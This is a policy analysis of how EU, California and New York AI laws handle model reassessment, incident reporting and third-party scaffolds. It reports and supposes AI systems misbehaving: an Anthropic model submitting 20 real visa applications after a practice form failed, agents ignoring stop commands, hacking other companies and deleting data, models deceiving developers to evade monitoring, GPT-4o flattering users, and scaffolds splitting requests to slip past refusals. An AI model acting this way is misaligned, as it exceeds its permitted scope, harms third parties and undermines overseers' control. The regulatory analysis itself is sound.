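When Meta announced its new framework on 8 April 2026, it also published a safety report on its model Muse Spark. Three months later it released Muse Spark 1.1, which it claimed surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). The new version was good at coding and video captioning, among other tasks. If Muse Spark is above California's compute threshold, Meta needed to publish a new transparency report only if version 1.1 was a substantial modification under Meta's own criteria.

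Other companies' tests could lead to different answers for such an update, none of which can be determined from a small version number such as 1.1. Under Google DeepMind's test, the claimed gains suggest materially better performance, but the need for a full assessment would also depend on whether those gains undermined the reasons for accepting the risks. OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. Anthropic would ask whether the update was significantly more capable than any model it had already analysed.

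A trigger that a company sets for itself can also add to its duties, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's policy at the time required a written case on the risks of a model pursuing its own goals if that model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic went further and promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published a new system card for Opus 4.6 and, on 10 February 2026, a public version of the sabotage report. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it was finding this harder to establish and was relying on more subjective assessments than it wanted.

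### Arguments for and against self-defined triggers

When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, it argued that the law should set light minimum standards that can adapt as agreement on good practice develops, and should not lock in technical methods that may soon make little sense. Its proposal for a federal law would require developers to update a system card after a substantial modification, but the company's summary does not define that term. Anthropic also argued that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices when competition increases.

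The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, says that early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. It also says that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in capabilities. Developers who set their own triggers for reassessment avoid part of this problem because they can change a test within weeks, while a legislature may need years.

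Critics object that the same freedom lets a developer narrow its own duties. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Because he considers flexibility the basic principle of the new policy, he gives its exact wording less weight than he normally would. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the April update an improvement overall, but objected that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

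Outside review could partly answer these objections. Anthropic must have an outsider review a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has also been able to request a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This check doesn't cover the substance of Anthropic's decisions, so the reviewer would probably not question a judgement that a new model was not significantly more capable.

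A fixed trigger is useful because people can see when a company misses it. Because its policy contained a date, Anthropic could report that it was three days late. If a company wrongly decides that an update is immaterial, it misses no date, and outsiders may never learn that it considered the question. The state laws also give cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, since a developer must comply with whatever it writes. A developer that promises to retest every three months could breach that duty four times a year, whereas saying that it "may" retest creates almost no duty.

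A fixed minimum would remove much of this incentive and still let developers add their own triggers. The Code roughly does this by combining six-monthly updates with trigger points that signatories choose. California and New York could add a similar minimum without defining "substantially modified", for instance by requiring a large frontier developer to confirm every six months that its latest transparency report still describes the model accurately, or to publish a new one.

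## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

Developers can largely choose when to reassess a model, but they have less choice about reporting serious harm it has contributed to. In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report any death the model directly or indirectly led to. California and New York require reports for only a few kinds of event, most of which involve an injury or a catastrophe. An expensive cyberattack that hurts nobody will therefore usually have to be reported in the EU but not in either state.

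### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

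The definition concerns AI systems, such as the security company's agent, while Article 55 applies to the developer of the model inside the system. But according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, the developer should report when the development or use of its model causes a serious incident, so it can't ignore an incident just because another company built the agent.

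An indirect contribution is enough. If an agent gives an engineer a wrong instruction and the engineer wrecks a water pump by following it, the model has indirectly led to the damage, even though a person made the final decision. The Act doesn't specify how remote the connection can be, but if a burglar used the model only to translate an email to an accomplice, the link would probably be too weak.

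Article 55(1)(c), which the law firm act legal quotes in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. It sets no number of days. Commitment 9 of the Code does, for the companies that have signed it:

| What the model led to | First report due within | Example |
|---|---|---|
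| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An agent destroys a power station's control system |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | Criminals copy the developer's weights |
| A person's death | 10 days | A hospital's agent miscalculates a dose and a patient dies |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | An agent rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity |

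A developer has more time to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading and the authorities may be able to stop it. If one incident has several of these effects, the developer should meet the shortest deadline. The deadlines are probably in calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. A developer may miss a deadline only in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

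The Code's list includes cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition does not mention them separately. The European Commission's text of the Code gives the Act's definition priority if the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that a data theft that damages no property and violates nobody's rights is not a serious incident. The argument is weak for a signatory, because the Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, and many data thefts affect privacy, a fundamental right.

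Official guidance does not settle the question. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on a separate duty in Article 73, under which providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the draft explains key terms such as "serious incident" but applies only to those systems. If a company's product counts as high-risk, one accident could lead to separate reports from the company and the model's developer.

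### From the first report to the final one

The first report must cover seven points: the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available material on the model's involvement, the developer's response, and any recommendations the developer has for the authorities. The developer only has to give this information to the best of its knowledge, and it records in the report anything it doesn't yet know.

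Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and limit the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so in a difficult case the developer could be sending updates for a year or more. The developer must send the final report within 60 days of the resolution.

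The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related pattern the developer found through monitoring, both of which usually take longer to establish. The analysis covers the model outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. If the security company's agent had attacked the wrong machine, the root cause might be a scaffold that dropped the list of permitted targets from a long task record. The developer might also find 14 earlier cases in which the agent tried a forbidden address and failed to connect.

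The developer may need the security company's logs to find this information. The Code does not require the company to share them, so the developer would benefit from a contractual right to them.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that follow Commitment 9. Developers that have not signed the Code could also use it. act legal criticises the form for having no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an official could mistake an update on an old attack for a report of a new one.

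Signatories may report similar incidents together if they submit the report by the deadline for the earliest one. For example, if the same flaw led to 12 break-ins in four days, a developer could describe them all in one report. Signatories must keep their records for at least five years from the date of the record or of the incident, whichever is later.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

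The state laws require every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident". AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act list the same four kinds:

- **Weights:** someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
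- **Loss of control:** a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Under the state laws, deception is the only kind of incident that must be reported before anyone has suffered harm. If criminals copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them to injure anyone, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days but would not have to tell either state. A fatal mistake may also fall outside the states' list of reportable incidents. If the hospital's agent miscalculated the dose while doing exactly what its user had asked, neither state would require a report, because nobody would have lost control of the agent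 and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

The statutes do not define "loss of control". An agent that continues after its user has told it to stop is a clear case. It is less clear whether the term covers an agent that follows its instructions in a dangerous way.

The states also ask for less information. Their reporting forms require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, objects that the state laws, including Illinois's new one, don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

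If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, this rule excludes imminent dangers that are not already critical safety incidents. For example, if an out-of-control agent were about to shut down a hospital's ventilators but had not yet hurt anyone, the event would probably not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer. Any responsible company would call the hospital and the police anyway, but the statutes do not clearly require it.

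The duty covers only models above the compute threshold. California encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this kind of gap urgent. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running locally, could power a worm that spreads by itself from device to device and adapts its strategy as it goes. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting for open models and agents as well.

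Both states can also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead, if it is at least roughly as strict. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but California's law does not require one.

### When each reporting period begins

A deadline of 15 days means little without a starting point, and the three regimes use different ones.

| Regime | Time allowed | The period begins when the developer |
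|---|---|---|
| The Code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident |
| SB 53 | 15 days | discovers the critical safety incident |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe so |
| Both states, imminent danger | 24 hours | discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk to life or of serious injury |

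Suppose the security company's agent is testing a hospital's network on Monday, 1 February 2027. It ignores a command to stop and switches off an infusion pump, and a patient suffers a serious injury. On Wednesday a local newspaper reports that a patient was hurt during a computer failure, without mentioning AI. On Friday the security company emails the agent's logs and an account of what happened to the developer's support address. A support worker reads the email on Monday, 8 February. The developer's safety team confirms the account on Friday, 12 February.

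The newspaper article starts none of the periods, because a reader could not have connected the accident with the model. If the article had named the security company's agent, and the developer had known that the agent ran on its model, the developer would have had good reason to ask questions at once.

The email matters most in New York. It contains enough facts for a reasonable belief, so the 72 hours probably begin when the support worker reads it. They would then end on Thursday, 11 February, a day before the safety team finishes its checks. The developer could argue that a support worker's knowledge is not the company's, and the statute does not settle this. But a company that wants to meet the deadline should train its support staff to recognise such an email and pass it on within hours.

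The developer has more time in California. The report would be due on 23 February if "discovering" means reading the email on 8 February, or on 27 February if it means confirming the email's contents on 12 February.

In the EU, the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement on 8 February. The Code requires a report even if the developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the injury. The report is due by 23 February for serious harm to health, or by 13 February if the episode also counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.

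The Code also makes it harder for a developer to remain unaware of incidents. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. The state laws don't require this kind of review. Signatories must also tell customers and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting an incident to the developer or the authorities.

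In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. However, OpenAI told the institute that it had response leads, on-call staff and set thresholds for escalating problems. It could also withdraw a model version worldwide, and had done so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

### A cyberattack that costs $30 million

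Suppose that on Monday, 1 March 2027, the security company's agent is testing another client's network without anyone watching. It finds a password for a logistics company that shares a server with the client, breaks into that company's systems and deletes its databases and backups. The logistics company spends $12 million restoring data and replacing equipment, and loses $18 million in sales. Nobody is injured. On 9 March the security company tells the developer what its agent did.

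In the EU this is probably a serious incident. The agent is an AI system, and it destroyed data and made equipment unusable, which is serious harm to property if "property" includes data. The lost sales are weaker grounds because they are a financial loss rather than property damage, but the other $12 million should be enough. The Code also lists cyberattacks by name. The model's involvement is easy to show because it wrote the commands that deleted the databases. A badly designed scaffold would not remove the developer's duty to report, because the model still contributed directly or indirectly. The scaffold's role belongs in the root-cause analysis.

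The two-day deadline probably doesn't apply. Even if the warehouses counted as critical infrastructure, they reopened after a week, so the disruption was not irreversible. A signatory would then have to meet these dates:

| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The agent attacks the logistics company |
| 9 March | The developer learns of its model's involvement |
| 14 March | First report due, five days later |
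| 11 April | First update due, if the developer reported on 14 March |
| 20 April | The developer completes its corrective measures, which resolves the incident |
| 19 June | Final report due, 60 days later |

In California and New York, the developer probably has nothing to report. Nobody gained access to the model's weights, and the model did not deceive its developer. Nobody was injured, so the developer would not have to report a loss of control even if one occurred. The remaining possibility is harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack without human oversight, as this was, could qualify, but the damage would have had to be over 33 times as large.

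A catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm, and it has not really materialised until that harm happens. A lawyer could argue that a smaller harm can also result from such a risk, for instance if the same attack could easily have spread to a thousand companies, but this broader reading would leave the threshold with little purpose. California officials seem to take the narrower view. They said that a 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), although OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

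Small changes to the facts can reverse the result. If the agent had ignored a command to stop and a forklift in one of the warehouses had then broken a worker's arm, the developer would have to report in both states, even if the whole incident had cost only $50,000. If the agent had instead hidden its commands from the developer's monitoring, the developer might have had to report the deception even if it caused no damage. If the agent had attacked 34 companies at a cost of $30 million each, the total of $1.02 billion would count only if the attacks formed a single incident. Both laws count intangible property, so deleted data is more likely to qualify. The California State Assembly's analysis and New York's text both exclude losses in the value of equity, such as a fall in the victim's share price.

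### Near misses and over-reporting

Signatories don't have to file an incident report for a near miss, a serious incident that could have happened but did not. They must take near misses into account when they identify risks, and the AI Office may learn of one through an updated Model Report. But an update can take weeks or months, and it will describe the near miss in detail only if the near miss undermined the reasons for accepting a risk.

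*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. No state law would have required a report, although the same weakness could do real damage if the next form moved money or ordered medicine.

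GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the more serious cases. The case for reporting near misses is strong, because they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults with much less harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, also includes near misses in its working definition of an incident.

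The main objection is that officials could receive more reports than they can use. Under the Code's definition, almost every blocked hacking attempt might count as a near miss. If ten developers each reported 500 of them a month and an official spent half an hour on each, reading them would take 2,500 hours a month, or about 16 full-time staff. Officials could easily miss a report of a serious fault among them. Lawyers would add to the number by reporting doubtful cases to avoid a penalty.

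A narrower rule would avoid most of this. Developers could report individually only those near misses in which every safeguard failed and luck prevented the harm, and send monthly totals for the rest. The Code already accepts aggregate data on near misses as part of an incident report. A voluntary channel could take cases below the mandatory threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also considers combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information and how to ensure that the government receives enough of it about serious incidents among the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53.

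The same danger exists on a smaller scale under the current EU rules, because an indirect link and a reasonable suspicion are enough for a report. The Code limits the burden by letting developers report similar incidents together and by matching the detail required to the severity. A few unnecessary reports about serious harm also seem better than a missed incident, since officials can close a weak case quickly but can't investigate one that nobody reported.

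### Confidentiality and its costs

Incident reports are mostly secret. In the EU, the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act protect what signatories send to the AI Office. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws, although officials may pass them to other parts of government. When California shares reports this way, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may consider the same risks but does not have to. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a confidential online portal for both developers and the public, which it describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

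There are good reasons to keep incident reports secret. A detailed account of the logistics attack would help other attackers until the companies involved had repaired the flaws. A developer is also likely to write more openly if its report won't immediately become public.

However, confidentiality does not protect a developer from lawsuits. Signatories recognise in a recital that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with the EU's data protection rules, under which a company that reports a breach does not automatically face a sanction, but the firm thinks it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. A court hearing the logistics company's $30 million claim could still be very interested in the developer's root-cause analysis.

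IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours, which would protect companies from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. GovAI proposes a trial of them. Critics can fairly object that a company should not escape responsibility for an attack by reporting it. A safe harbour that only barred the victim from using the report itself as evidence would meet this objection, because the victim could still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses.

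Secrecy also keeps useful information from people who could act on it. Another company that uses a similar scaffold would want to know that the agent had lost its list of permitted targets, but the Code does not require the developer or the AI Office to tell that company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to privately share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. Security companies, hospitals and researchers would still depend on public information. Regulators could publish a short account of the cause after the repair, without naming the developer or giving the commands.

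The public has no official figures yet on how well the reporting works. California's portal page does not list the number of reports received. The state must publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 1 January 2027, and New York must do so from 1 January 2028. These annual summaries must not reveal trade secrets or endanger security. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, even an anonymous description could identify a company, so the summaries may contain little more than totals. California's first total could well be zero even if there had been many attacks like the one on the logistics company.

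## Whether the duties reach capability added by others' scaffolds and tools

A new scaffold can make a released model much better at hacking long before there is an incident to report. If the model's weights stay the same, only the Code clearly requires the developer to respond. California and New York require nothing new until serious harm occurs, unless the developer has promised more in its own safety framework. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will place some duties on the company that builds the finished system, but not before December 2027.

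### Scaffolds that a signatory must anticipate

Under recital (b) of the Code, developers should consider the reasonably foreseeable software around a model and the computing power available to it. According to the European Commission's text, both can change how well safeguards work. For example, a model might refuse to break into a hospital's network but carry out each step when a scaffold presents the steps as separate, harmless-looking requests.

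A developer can foresee that people will build better scaffolds, even if nobody can yet describe them. Recital (g) supports this broad reading of what is foreseeable, because it directs signatories to extrapolate from the course of research and development when they identify systemic risks. A developer could argue for a narrower reading, in which it can foresee only software that already exists or that somebody has described.

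Appendix 3.2 turns the general idea into a testing standard. In a full assessment, signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, for instance by adjusting the scaffold, tools and computing power, improving the prompts and fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, their tests must match two things:

- the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the developer's own risk scenarios
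- the expected use of the model, with equivalent scaffolds or tools

The developer writes the risk scenarios itself, so it has some control over the first requirement. If its scenario involves a lone criminal with one chip and one day, it has to try at least the five methods that Wei and colleagues gave their attacker. A scenario with a better-funded attacker would require more.

The Code describes typical attackers for the protection of model weights, but not for this purpose. Signatories normally have to guard unpublished weights against groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A developer that expects such a group to try to steal its model could hardly assume that the group would then use it with a simple scaffold.

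For the second requirement, the developer must consider products planned for its model. It must also consider products that already use similar models, if it knows about them and can't rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. If a competitor's customers run a similar model as a hacking agent with a command line and a budget of 5 million tokens, the developer has to test an equivalent setup, even if none of its own customers has built one.

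### A safety margin for later scaffolds

Developers can't test a model with scaffolds that don't exist yet, so the safety margin in Measure 4.1 has to allow for capability gains from later scaffolds. The measure also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which developers can use to estimate the margin.

The developer in the running example considers a hacking score of 60% dangerous and accepts the risk only for scores up to 45%. Suppose new scaffolds raised the scores of its last three models by 9, 12 and 14 points in the year after release. Another 14-point gain could take a model released at 45% to 59%, leaving a margin of one point for everything else that might go wrong.

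The margin looks even smaller given that Wei and colleagues found a relative gain of more than 40% within a small budget. A 40% gain would raise a score from 45% to 63%. To stay below 60%, the developer would have to set its limit below about 43%. The real gain could be smaller, because Wei and colleagues used fairly easy tasks, or larger, because an attacker may have more than one day.

Measure 4.1 requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify how long it must last. The routine interval for updating the report on a developer's most capable models is six months, but those updates can stop once a better model is on the market, while customers continue to improve their scaffolds for the old one. A margin that covers only six months of progress would then be too small.

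### Scaffolds that appear after release

The Code's glossary defines the use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors". A material change in a model's use, or in its integration into AI systems, is one of the grounds for updating a Model Report. A developer may therefore have to reassess an unchanged model because of a customer's scaffold, if the scaffold materially undermines the developer's reasons for accepting the risk.

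A change in the model's "affordances" is a separate ground, and it is less clear whether other people's tools also count under it. The Code gives "access to additional tools" as an example but does not specify who provides the access. A developer could argue that if the affordances ground covered other companies' tools, the ground on integrations would be largely redundant.

Whether customers' tools count as affordances affects the six-monthly update. A developer can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, and the exception does not mention integrations. If customers' tools count, hardly any widely used model will qualify, because customers constantly add tools. If they don't, the developer could skip the routine update despite new scaffolds, and would have to update the report only if one of them undermined the report's reasoning. Counting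 the tools fits the Code's purpose better, but it would also require updates for trivial ones.

Third parties do not have to wait for the developer's assessment before introducing a scaffold, because the rule requiring a completed reassessment beforehand covers only deliberate changes to the model. Once the developer knows of the scaffold, it has the usual "reasonable amount of time" to respond.

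The duty is therefore limited in several places by what the developer knows. It must test setups used with similar models only if it knows of them, and document how its model fits into AI systems only as far as it is aware. But it can't avoid the duty by not looking, because the Code's example methods of monitoring include watching software repositories and public forums. If 20,000 people had used a public hacking scaffold for four months, a developer that had never heard of it would have trouble showing that its monitoring was appropriate. If a criminal group kept the same scaffold secret, the developer would probably have no duty to act until it found traces of it.

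### "Combination with other software" in the state laws

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "combination with other software", and New York uses the same definition. Catastrophic risk includes risk from deployment, so a large frontier developer can't ignore a foreseeable and material risk just because another company will write the scaffold.

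Harm from a model combined with others' scaffolds or tools doesn't count if the model "did not materially contribute" to it, a phrase that neither law defines. If a program tries a list of known flaws against a network and uses the model only to summarise the results, the model has contributed little to the break-in. If the model chooses the flaws, writes the attack code and changes the plan when a firewall blocks it, its contribution is clearly material, even if the scaffold made the attack possible.

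Comparing the frontier model with another model could help in doubtful cases. If the same scaffold breaks into 50 of 100 test networks with the frontier model and 48 with an old free model, the developer can argue that its model made little difference. It could not argue this if the old model succeeded only 10 times. Even in the first case, a court might decide that the frontier model contributed materially because it carried out the attack.

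Developers must still consider scaffolds despite the exclusion, but the laws require little of them once a model is on the market. A scaffold published by someone else does not change what the developer deploys, so it never triggers a new transparency report by itself.

A clause of New York's RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, also preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. After an attack, the developer could blame the scaffold's author. Doing so would probably not excuse a missing incident report, because the law penalises the failure to report, not the harm itself.

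### A public scaffold for hacking

Suppose that in May 2027 university researchers publish a free scaffold for testing network security. The developer's model solves 35% of a set of hacking tasks with the developer's own scaffold and 52% with the new one. The developer sees the scaffold on a public leaderboard and confirms the result a week later.

Under the Code, the developer has to reassess the model and update its Model Report, because the report lists a score above 45%, with any tools, as a condition under which the risk might no longer be acceptable. The score is still below the dangerous level of 60%, but it is 7 points into the 15-point safety margin.

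The developer can't withdraw the scaffold, but it can limit what people do with it if the model is available only through an API. It could lower the token budget for unknown customers, block requests that look like the scaffold's, or allow hacking only for security companies whose identity it has checked. These measures won't work if people have already downloaded the weights. The developer could change the licence for new users, but criminals would ignore it.

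The Code's list of grounds for an update does not bind a developer that has not signed it, so the Commission would have to show that ignoring a 17-point jump was inadequate under Article 55.

In California and New York, the developer doesn't have to publish anything new. Its transparency report from January can still show 35%. If its framework promises new tests when better scaffolds appear, the developer has to run them. The researchers have no duties under these laws because they haven't trained a frontier model.

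The AI Act's high-risk rules will probably not help either. A network-testing agent is probably not a high-risk system, and Article 25(4) exempts people who publish tools under a free and open-source licence from the duty to make agreements with companies that use them. The developer would then be the only company with a duty to reassess anything, and only in the EU.

### A model connected to laboratory equipment

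Suppose a biotechnology company connects the model to a robot that measures and mixes liquids. The model can now plan an experiment, run it, read the results and try again overnight. Its answers to chemistry questions have not changed, but a person no longer has to do the practical work.

The Code lists access to physical systems as a possible source of systemic risk, and it requires signatories to always assess the risk that a model helps with biological and chemical weapons. If a developer expects customers to use the model with laboratory robots, or knows that they do so with a similar model, it has to test the model with equivalent access. It could do this in a simulated laboratory, since the Code includes simulations among its example methods.

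If the developer didn't foresee the connection before release, its significance depends largely on what the Model Report assumed. The developer might have accepted the risk because making a toxin requires practical skills that a chatbot can't provide. The robot now provides some of those skills, so even one customer's setup could undermine that justification. If the report had already assumed a skilled team with a modern laboratory, a setup at a licensed company with trained staff would probably change little.

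If a customer connects a model to a laboratory robot through an API, the developer may learn of the connection from the tool descriptions in the requests. It could then allow laboratory tools only for customers who show they have suitable staff and safety rules. If someone runs the model from downloaded weights, the developer might learn of the robot only from a research paper.

Under the two state laws, the robot matters if it creates a foreseeable and material risk that the model will give expert-level help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Both laws exclude information that is publicly available from other sources. This exclusion applies more clearly to a model that repeats a published recipe than to one that uses a robot to carry it out. Commands to a robot provide practical help, which weakens any argument by a developer that they are also just information.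 Whether or not the exclusion applies, connecting the robot does not require a new transparency report.

Whether the biotechnology company has duties under the AI Act depends on the equipment and its purpose. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The European Union narrowed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026, explaining that systems meant only for automation, convenience or better performance do not have a safety function. But the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A model that only plans routine experiments would probably fall outside it, while one that controls the ventilation for toxic gases might be covered.

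### An orchestrator with several developers' models

An orchestrator is a scaffold that divides a job among several models and combines their work. One company's model might plan a computer break-in, another company's model might write the code, and an open-weight model might do whatever the other two refuse. In a hypothetical test, the three models solve 35%, 38% and 20% of the hacking tasks alone, and 55% together.

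Signatories have to take such combinations into account because the Code's sources of systemic risk include access to other AI models and interactions with them. The open-weight model also makes the other developers' safeguards less effective, the kind of effect mentioned in recital (b). If a developer knows that people use similar models in this way, its tests have to include an equivalent arrangement, which could use one of its own models in place of a competitor's.

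Each signatory has to decide whether the risk from its own model is acceptable, and the Code does not divide the gain between the developers. The planner's developer and the coder's developer might therefore both have to update their reports because of the same orchestrator. This duplicates some work, but it is safer than letting each developer attribute the whole gain to the others. A recital encourages developers to share test methods, which could reduce the duplication. The Code's example safeguards include ways to identify models and monitor incidents among AI agents, which could help investigators find out which model did what.

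The state laws also treat each model separately. The other models are presumably "other software", so a developer has to assess whether its own model would materially contribute to a catastrophe. If a joint attack destroyed $2 billion of data without human oversight, the developers of the planner and the coder would probably both have to report it, provided both models exceed the compute threshold. If the open-weight model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, its developer would not have to report anything, even if the model carried out the most harmful step.

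In the EU, the company that sells the orchestrator may also have duties. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, several AI systems that together influence a decision count as one system for classification. So a company couldn't avoid the rules for a recruitment system by splitting it into one agent that reads applications and another that ranks them.

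### The provider of a high-risk system

The provider of the finished system carries most duties under the high-risk rules. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes a provider as an organisation that develops a high-risk system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The developer of the underlying model is not the system's provider unless it also sells the system.

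Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company takes over as provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants could become the provider.

The original provider must then help the new one by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving targeted access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use might leave the employer without help.

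A company that supplies only a model can't use that exception. Under Article 25(4), it must agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Since July 2026 the paragraph has explicitly named suppliers of AI models. It exempts free and open-source tools, such as scaffolds, but not general-purpose models, so the developer of an open-weight model still needs an agreement. A company that builds a high-risk orchestrator from three developers' models needs an agreement with each developer.

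The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data about the system throughout its lifetime after release, to check whether it still meets the legal requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, and the Commission's *Recital 155* adds other devices and software. A recruitment company would therefore have to find out whether a new tool made its agent less accurate, but not whether the tool made the underlying model better at hacking.

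The provider must also report serious incidents to the national authority where they occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows at most two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry, so a company that normally repairs its scaffold within an hour would have to notify them first.

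The national authority usually supervises the system, and the AI Office supervises the model. If the same company or corporate group makes both, the AI Office supervises both, with some exceptions. An accident involving the orchestrator could therefore require a national authority to investigate the system while the AI Office questions three developers about their models.

### What the postponement leaves uncovered

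The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

| Kind of system | Example | High-risk duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act | An agent that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Certain regulated products and their safety components | An AI system that controls the dose in a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
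| Machinery | An AI safety component in an industrial robot | Through separate machinery rules, due by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems outside these categories | Probably the security company's agent | None |

The postponement covers Article 25 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but the recital announcing it does not mention Articles 72 and 73. Because those two articles apply only to high-risk systems, they should have no practical effect until the classification rules apply. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027. After the July amendment, Latvia's central bank still listed the Commission's guidance on classification and on incident reports as drafts.

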